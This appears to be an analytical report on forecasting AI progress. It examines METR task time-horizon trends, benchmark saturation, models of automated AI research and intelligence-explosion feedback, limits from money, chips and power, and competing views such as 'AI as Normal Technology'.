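Errors shrank when Farmer and Lafond used longer records, increasing m from 4 to 16, which suggests that the average rates of improvement were fairly stable. But their test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. They had dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known to leave out.

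Measuring progress against something other than the calendar doesn't solve the problem. Some forecasters prefer Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed proportion each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with extrapolating costs over time and found that when one forecast was far off, the other was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

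### From one hour to 27

The best-known trend in AI ability is in the task time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

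If a model has a two-hour task time horizon, it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a task time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

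In March 2025 the task time horizon of the best models was about one hour, and METR put its doubling time near seven months. Continuing at that pace for the 20 months to November 2026 gives:

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The old trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027.

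There were signs of the change before then, but they were hard to interpret. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Over ten years these amount to 19, 28 and 41 doublings, so the fastest forecast ends up more than six million times higher than the slowest. Farmer and Lafond's results favour using the longest record, but only if the underlying pace is constant. If it changed in 2024, the earlier years are misleading. Farmer and Lafond mention that errors can grow even faster than their formula predicts when the pace changes, although they saw no need to allow for this in their own data.

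METR's error range didn't cover that possibility either. For the original tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2019 at between 162 and 223 days, and even forecasts based on those two figures differ 70-fold after ten years. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is far below that range. METR had calculated the range by resampling its tasks and test runs, which showed how much the result depended on the ones it happened to use, not how much the pace might change in future.

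Some of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. In January, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. One version of GPT-4 scored 57% lower on the new set and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend between them steeper. But Epoch AI also found faster progress on three measures, so the new tasks may not explain all of the speed-up. Those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

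### 2,000 working years or 146 million

The projections below start from a task time horizon of 27 hours and assume it keeps growing at either the old pace or the new one. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 290 hours | 2,700 hours | 9 |
| 5 | 5 working years | 1,400 working years | 270 |
| 10 | 2,000 working years | 146 million working years | 75,000 |

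The two-year figures are at least possible to imagine, because one is a project of about seven weeks and the other is a project of well over a year.

Neither ten-year figure is a sensible forecast. Nobody can time a person on a task that takes 2,000 years, and 146 million working years is nearly as much work as everyone employed in the United States does in a year. That much work also wouldn't be a single task under METR's definition, which requires a coherent piece of work that nobody can easily divide into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, still count as a one-hour task.

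Cotra, who now works at METR, suspects in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the task time horizon will stop being a useful measure well before 2036. Cotra points out that longer projects are easier to divide among people. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can divide up a month-long software project, and projects that take years are almost always shared. If every long project is a collection of shorter tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the parts. Its time horizon would then have no upper limit, so it would no longer make sense to measure progress by how fast the horizon doubles.

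Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. That might rescue the idea, but the new measure would start with no past data.

The pace could also change again, for example if AI takes over more of the research or if companies run short of money, chips or power. The measurements so far can't show whether a limit is near. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and later levels off. But the early part of such a curve looks just like unlimited growth, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

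### Tests that wear out

A better forecast would need a longer record, but few AI tests last long enough to provide one. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. FrontierMath scores, for example, rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. Once models score close to the maximum, the benchmark can't show how much better the next model is, so researchers replace it with a harder one and the old series ends.

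METR built its measure partly to avoid having a maximum score, since a length of time has none. But the measure still needs tasks that are hard enough for the models, and most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. METR then increased the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but its *Progress Report* (2026), covering the months to February, already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and by November it was using newer and harder tasks.

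Each new set of test tasks makes the trend harder to follow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a task time horizon of about 5.3 hours in late 2025. If the 27 hours measured a year later were on the same scale, the doubling time would be about five months, but METR's figure is 3.6 months. Combining the old and new measurements therefore gives the wrong pace, perhaps because the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length.

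Long tasks also take many hours of skilled work to prepare. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, and doubling the length of the tasks would double that. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set and relied on estimates for the rest.

With so few useful tasks, the results become very uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a task time horizon of about 12 hours, but according to Cotra, the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Tasks were already scarce in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the year's progress was in time horizons between one and four hours, a range where METR had just 14 tasks. Choices about the analysis also matter more when there are few tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the results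 for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors had already complained that many people overstated how precise the measurements were.

Some work calls for judgement, and a computer can't mark it. METR included tasks of this kind in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both abilities matter in research, and neither has a long record to extrapolate.

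### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

Not every measurement error ruins a long-range forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The task time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

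Over ten years, a small error in the doubling time matters more than a larger error in today's figure. If today's figure is 2.3 times too high, a forecast for 2036 will also be 2.3 times too high, which at the current pace puts it only about four months ahead of events. If the doubling time is really 10% longer than 3.6 months, the forecast for 2036 will be eight times too high. ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling time could be biased because METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which nobody outside METR can check.

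A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes in 2023, so progress over the following two years probably looked faster than it was. This can't explain the rapid growth since then, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length for tasks longer than 30 minutes.

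Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer, so a test can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If so, "the pace of AI progress" has no single value, and a precise extrapolation of one measure may be a poor guide to ability in general.

The pace may also differ outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam found that the gap was widening.

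Naam is right that tidy tests overstate what AI can do in messy jobs. The size of the gap is less certain, because an 80% success threshold is very demanding in real work. If more than a fifth of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password, even the shortest tasks will miss that threshold. But if AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests, a forecaster who extrapolates the tests will be further off every year, even if the test trend continues unchanged.

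No current measure of general AI ability covers ten years. METR's begins with a model from 2019, and its earliest results come from the original task set. Farmer and Lafond needed six yearly values to make a forecast, so they needed at least 16 to check one made ten years ahead. METR won't have 16 yearly values until 2034, and only if it can keep the old and new results comparable.

### Where trends still work

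Extending a trend can still be useful for forecasting the next year or two. METR's trend of doubling every seven months underestimated progress, but by less than two doublings after 20 months. Expecting the same number of extra minutes each year would have been much less accurate, since the best models had taken about six years to reach one hour. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the pooled forecast did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

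Cotra's forecasts illustrate how hard it is to improve on a trend by judgement. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a task time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought progress might be speeding up and forecast 24 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours a few weeks later, Cotra decided that the forecast was far too low and guessed more than 100. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, much closer to both the trend and the first forecast than to the revised one. This is only one test, and an imperfect one, because the new tasks may be harder than the ones Cotra had in mind.

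Forecasting when AI will reach a given level is also less sensitive to errors about the pace than forecasting its level in a given year. Starting from 27 hours, a model needs about 6.2 doublings to reach a task that takes one person a working year. That would happen in autumn 2028 at the faster pace and in mid-2030 at the slower one. These dates are less than two years apart, even though the same two doubling times give answers for 2036 that differ 75,000-fold. To measure progress at that level, METR would still have to find year-long tasks and people willing to spend a year on each.

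## How do automated research and limits on money, chips and power change the forecast?

Progress in AI has so far come from human researchers using a rapidly growing supply of compute. Both conditions could change well before 2046. AI systems already do some of the research at the companies that build them, and progress could speed up if they take over the rest. But compute depends on money, electricity and chip factories, which can't keep growing at recent rates for 20 years. Anyone who extends today's trend to 2046 assumes that any speed-up from automated research will roughly cancel out the effect of slower growth in compute.

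### A feedback loop in software

The case for a speed-up is about software efficiency, which is how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. The more easy ideas remain to be found, the higher r is.

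Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI that is twice as efficient gets through twice as much of it on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then makes research twice as fast. But the next doubling also takes more work than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r), because the total that has to grow is larger. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

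If r is exactly 1, the extra work and the extra speed cancel out, and the doubling time stays the same. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Each doubling takes | After 20 doublings, the next takes | The first 20 take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | about 5 weeks | 8 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 1 year | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 32 years | 164 years |

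After two years, efficiency would have doubled 2.1 times if r = 1.2 and 1.9 times if r = 0.8, and few measurements of AI are precise enough to detect that difference. Over 20 doublings, though, the doubling time would fall about 10-fold if r = 1.2 and rise 32-fold if r = 0.8.

The formula can't hold forever, because with r = 1.2 it gives infinitely many doublings before the tenth year. It assumes that r stays constant, that efficiency has no upper limit, and that AI needs neither people nor extra chips for its experiments. Twenty doublings would be a millionfold gain in efficiency, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

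### Is r above or below 1?

Davidson and Houlden give the most detailed estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If r were 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and if it were 3.6, only 0.6 times as long. They expected full automation to immediately speed up progress to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, and gave about a 60% chance that progress would then keep accelerating, at least at first.

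These figures rest on little data. When *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden's wide range at least shows how little anyone knows about r.

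Other estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r at about 0.8 for computer chess, where programmers have kept unusually good records. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges that include values above and below 1 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The measures of both effort and progress are very imperfect.

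A moderate error in measuring effort can move r from above 1 to below 1. Suppose efficiency rose eightfold, which is three doublings. If cumulative effort rose about sixfold over the same period (2.5 doublings), r is 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2. If effort rose about thirteenfold (3.75 doublings), r is 3 ÷ 3.75 = 0.8. AI companies don't publish how much effort went into each improvement, so an outsider could easily be wrong by that much.

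### Ideas still need experiments

An AI that has a thousand ideas for training better models still has to test them, and the tests use chips. Economists often model this kind of dependence with a Cobb–Douglas formula, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. Suppose thinking and compute matter equally and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the amount of thinking then speeds up research by only √2, or about 1.4 times. With r = 1.2, the comparison between one doubling and the next becomes:

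2^(1/1.2) ÷ √2 ≈ 1.26

Each doubling now takes 26% longer than the last, so progress slows down at the same r that previously led to an explosion. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates only if r is above 2.

But more efficient software also reduces the compute that many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute. However, a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers will still have to run some tests that need a lot of compute.

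In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, so the exact percentages mean little, but they suggest that losing compute would hurt more than losing the same share of staff.

### How much of the research does AI already do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has some of the most detailed figures. OpenAI estimated that agents given tasks that would take a person two to four hours completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

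The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they had learned what agents are good at and given them more of those tasks, the average success rate would have risen even without better models.

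Agents still seem weakest at deciding what to investigate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. The researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important ideas for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

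By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The figure calls for caution because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise their slower scenarios if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, and at this pace that could happen soon.

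Automating part of the work can speed up research only so much, because the rest still takes time. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the speed-up would only be tenfold. As AI takes over more tasks, the speed of research therefore depends more on the tasks it does worst.

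The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They used an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, and estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the 95% range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

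METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. This is stronger evidence than a survey of how productive people feel, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

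Research should speed up when AI first takes over a large share of the work, even if r is below 1 and every later doubling is slower. A doubled pace therefore doesn't show whether r is above 1. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a forecast for 2036 also depends on what happens after that.

### When would one training run cost 1% of world output?

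Money sets the clearest limit. Suppose the most expensive training run of 2026 costs $1 billion and the cost grows 2.5-fold a year. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so 1% of it is $1.2 trillion, or 1,200 times as much. If world output grows by 5% a year, including inflation, the cost reaches 1% after:

ln(1,200) ÷ ln(2.5 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 8.2 years

That would be in 2034. The cost would equal world output in 2040, and in 2046 it would be nearly 300 times larger. These starting figures are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the first run cost $10 billion, the dates would come less than three years sooner.

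Spending could keep growing after reaching 1%, but it would have to grow much more slowly. If it grew only as fast as world output, and each dollar bought 40% more compute every year, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, instead of the recent four- to fivefold. Over ten years, compute would increase 47-fold at the slower rate, compared with more than a millionfold at the recent one.

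Electricity, chips and data have limits too. If AI used 1% of the world's electricity and that amount doubled every year, AI would need the entire supply within seven years. Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build, however much money a company has. The supply of human writing is also limited, and it isn't clear how far AI-generated text can replace it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the forecast for automated coding slightly later for this reason.

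Since 2024, companies have greatly increased the share of training compute they spend on reinforcement learning, which produced some of the recent growth. That share can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep rising at that rate. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo therefore thought in December 2025 that a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. Eleven months later METR reported faster progress instead, so any effect of this limit hasn't shown up yet.

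None of this shows when rapid progress will end. A limit expressed as a share of world output would rise if AI made the world much richer. The AI Futures Project projected the revenue of leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, to reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project acknowledges that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off. It still gives the calculation some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

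### Lifland's range runs from 2027 to 2085

The AI Futures Project's model includes both the feedback loop and the limits. It begins with METR's task time horizon, adjusts for changes in compute and staff, and estimates when AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. In the next stage, AI matches the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. AI can then do all the research, and what remains to be forecast is how quickly it improves itself.

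With Lifland's median settings, the model predicts that if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. That corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple formula. But doubling times got shorter in 38% of the simulations, so the model still leaves a substantial chance of an explosion.

In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The range extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said one reason the range extends so late is that compute and the number of human researchers are likely to grow more slowly in later years. If AI hasn't automated coding before then, it could take decades longer.

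Earlier versions of the model show how much its forecast depends on its structure. The model behind "AI 2027" inadvertently assumed that ideas never got harder to find. Correcting that and other overestimates of AI's early help to research delayed the forecast date by about two years. Counting the compute needed for experiments added another year, as did assuming slower growth in compute and staff. Other changes brought the total delay to about five years. The slower growth added only one year partly because the new date was just six years away. A slowdown in the 2030s would matter much more to a forecast for 2046.

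Some individual settings matter even more, such as whether each doubling of the task time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this setting alone could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model doesn't use the task time horizon and gives about 2032 for 99% automation of AI research, but it doesn't treat taste and engineering as separate skills.

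New evidence soon moved the dates again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. By August the AI Futures Project preferred a different starting point, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made them twice as fast, that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times, and that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

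log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That puts automated coding in spring 2028, but nobody knows the current speed-up. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 times in an internal survey. With the other numbers unchanged, a speed-up of 4 gives autumn 2027 and a speed-up of 1.04 gives spring 2030.

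The project found it encouraging that calculations based on speed-up, revenue and the task time horizon gave similar dates. This agreement is some evidence for the dates, but all three calculations rely on the same underlying model and on guesses by the same few people, so they could easily agree and all be wrong.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known opposing view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. After researchers invent a method, developers have to turn it into useful products, and companies have to reorganise their work around those products, which can't happen much faster than people and institutions change.

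They also doubt that research will suddenly accelerate. They accept that AI might greatly speed up the invention of new methods, but they think people will continue to automate AI research gradually, as they have for years. They note that researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas, so a large increase in papers need not bring an equal increase in progress.

| Assumption | AI Futures Project | Narayanan and Kapoor |
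|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | May start a rapid feedback loop | Continues a gradual process |
| Progress on benchmarks | A useful guide to real ability, with adjustments | Says little about usefulness in real jobs |
| What limits progress | Mainly compute and research taste | Also real-world experience, institutions and regulation |
| Large economic effects | Could follow within a few years | Take decades |

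The AI Futures Project reasonably replies that slow adoption by other institutions need not slow AI research, because an AI company can use its own models in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. Kokotajlo also argues that critics have spent ten years naming supposedly fundamental limits that deep learning then overcame, but takes two remaining weaknesses seriously: AI needs far more examples than people do, and it doesn't keep learning on the job.

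Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about benchmarks. In Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google, the task lengths in the original "AI 2027" scenario were more than 110 times too long. The project partly conceded the point when it switched from task lengths to how much AI speeds up programmers, which reflects the effect on real work but is much harder to measure.

The evidence from 2026 supports each side on a different question. A rise from under 1% to 26% of Anthropic's research in six months is hard to describe as gradual, even allowing for a generous measure. But forecasters who expected little effect on employment or economic output outside the AI companies have been right so far.

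The two camps are also closer than their titles suggest. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. So a forecaster doesn't have to choose between "decades" and "a few years" for all AI. The two camps mainly disagree about how likely such a system is in the next decade or so.

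### Political decisions, and forecasts that change behaviour

Even a perfect model of AI research couldn't predict whether governments will restrict it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Governments could also speed AI up, for example by paying for power stations or treating it as a race with another country.

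Accidents can have similar effects. By OpenAI's rough count, its researchers did 77% more safety work in September 2026 than in January. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributed the rise partly to the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody could have predicted that incident from 2025 trends.

Forecasts can also change the behaviour they describe. Sarma and colleagues count this problem, known as reflexivity, among the limitations of current methods. An investor who expects powerful AI by 2030 may pay for the data centres that make it possible, which helps the forecast come true. A government frightened by a forecast may instead impose limits that help prevent the predicted outcome. When AP (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast, the estimate gave another argument to people who were already calling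 for a slowdown.

AI forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict, which makes their past accuracy harder to interpret. If a warning leads to rules that prevent the event, the forecaster gets a bad score for a useful warning. If optimistic forecasts attract the money that makes them come true, the forecasters may seem to have understood the technology better than they did.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has left politics out of its forecasts, which give dates for what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible. Under that assumption, one of its authors gave a 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. To turn the 80% into a forecast of what will actually happen, a reader has to estimate the chance of a serious slowdown. If that chance is 30%, and a slowdown would delay automated coding past January 2035, the probability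 falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, because governments need to know how their choices would change the outcome. The AI Futures Project has started on this by adding a simulation of how the leading company trains its models, partly to estimate the effects of policies that limit compute. But if a government adopts such a policy, the August forecasts can't be scored, because their condition won't have been met.

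## Which trends behind AI are steady enough to project?

In 1980, forecasters predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only 3 or 4% too high after twenty years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes it among several old predictions that are precise enough to check.

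Population is easy to forecast partly because demographers have counted people for a long time, so one odd year hardly changes their estimate of the growth rate. A long record makes other quantities easier to forecast too. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, error in the estimated average rate becomes the main source of forecast error once a forecast covers a longer period than the record. This suggests a rough rule that a forecast should cover no more years than the record does.

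Births also come from the separate decisions of hundreds of millions of families, so variations in their choices mostly cancel out. If 10,000 independent buyers place orders of similar size, their total varies only a hundredth as much, in percentage terms, as one buyer's orders. If the buyers copy one another, the variations no longer cancel out. The population also changes slowly because most people alive in 2000 had been born by 1980.

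Forecasters can predict some quantities by counting planned projects instead of extending a trend. A power station due to open in 2029, for example, probably already has a site, a permit and a lender. Forecasting is also easier when the definition of what is being counted stays the same, as the definition of a person does. Other measures are less durable, and Open Philanthropy warns that people may have stopped collecting reliable figures by the time a long-range forecast comes due.

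### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

The best test of forecasts about slow-moving quantities comes from politics. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, and that nobody could fully score until 2022. The forecasts covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one verifiable test, and which would see their borders change or a region secede. Both kinds of change are rare, but they happen often enough that forecasters could not safely answer "never" every time.

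Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For each country, they gave the probability of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a formula that gives every country the same probability, the share of countries that did change. The formula is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: formula | Borders: all forecasters | Borders: formula |
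|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

These scores are much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, mostly because the events were rare. Someone who gave every nuclear declaration a 0% chance would have scored 0.12 at 25 years. The nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was still about half the formula's. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the formula's at ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. Border specialists did no better than anyone else.

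Forecasts of both nuclear proliferation and border changes became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but Tetlock and colleagues found that errors grew 2.5 times as fast on borders. They suggest that the science behind building a bomb is better understood than the politics behind a secession. A nuclear programme also needs special facilities that take years to build and that outsiders can sometimes see. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

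The evidence is thin because only those three countries changed their nuclear status, and participants spent about a minute on each country. Sceptics can fairly say that the researchers chose easy questions in a calm period, and Tetlock and colleagues concede this. The specialists had also considered nuclear war less likely than the other participants did, which made them look better because no war broke out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else.

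Still, the study shows that forecasts can be skillful 25 years ahead. It supports choosing to forecast quantities that change slowly and are clearly defined, but it didn't test the other features that make population predictable, and it wasn't about technology.

### Do AI's inputs pass?

The inputs to AI have some of these features, but none has them all. The end dates below are judgements based on how long each trend has been recorded and on any known obstacles.

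| Quantity | Record begins | Recent pace | Has the pace changed? | Defensible until about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train notable models | 2010 | up 4.3-fold a year | little so far | 2030 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2022 | up 2.5-fold a year | yes, from sixfold in 2023 | 2029 |
| Largest AI data centre | 2024 | up 3.3-fold a year | a pause until late 2027 | early 2028 |
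| Cost of a given benchmark score | early 2020s | down 13-fold a year | unclear, estimates disagree | 2028 |
| Model error for a given compute | 2020 | falls slightly with each doubling | revised in 2022 | 1,000 times the compute of 2025 |

Training compute has by far the longest record. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, gave the 4.3-fold figure in December 2026, using Epoch AI's database of 1,102 notable models. However, about half of those models have no compute figure, and many of the gaps are among the newest leading models. The trend may continue while outsiders lose the ability to measure it, which is the problem Open Philanthropy describes.

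By the rough rule, sixteen years of data would justify a forecast to 2042, but total chip supply sets an earlier limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while they lasted. It expected training compute to grow a thousandfold by 2030 and installed capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. One run would then need:

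2.5% × 1,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 39% of installed capacity

At those rates the share would pass 100% in about 2032. Companies could put that off by running each training job for longer or by buying chips faster, but projecting the old trend much beyond 2030 would be unwise.

### Chips: a young stock and a few big sellers

Chip sales have a shorter record, and their growth has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Growth may have slowed further in recent quarters, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, begins to report sales of its next generation of chips.

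There are so few sellers of AI chips that one company's product cycle can distort the world figure for computing power. Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of all AI computing power at over 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The buyers are also few and watch each other closely, so errors don't cancel out as they do among families.

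The existing stock of chips helps a forecaster somewhat, but less than in most industries, because so much of it is new. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year and no chips wear out, the past year's sales make up 60% of all the chips in use. If sales then stay flat, the stock still grows by 60% over the next year, compared with 150% if sales keep growing at the same rate. Next year's total will therefore be between 1.6 and 2.5 times today's, unless sales fall or grow even faster. That range is useful for one year, but it widens quickly after that.

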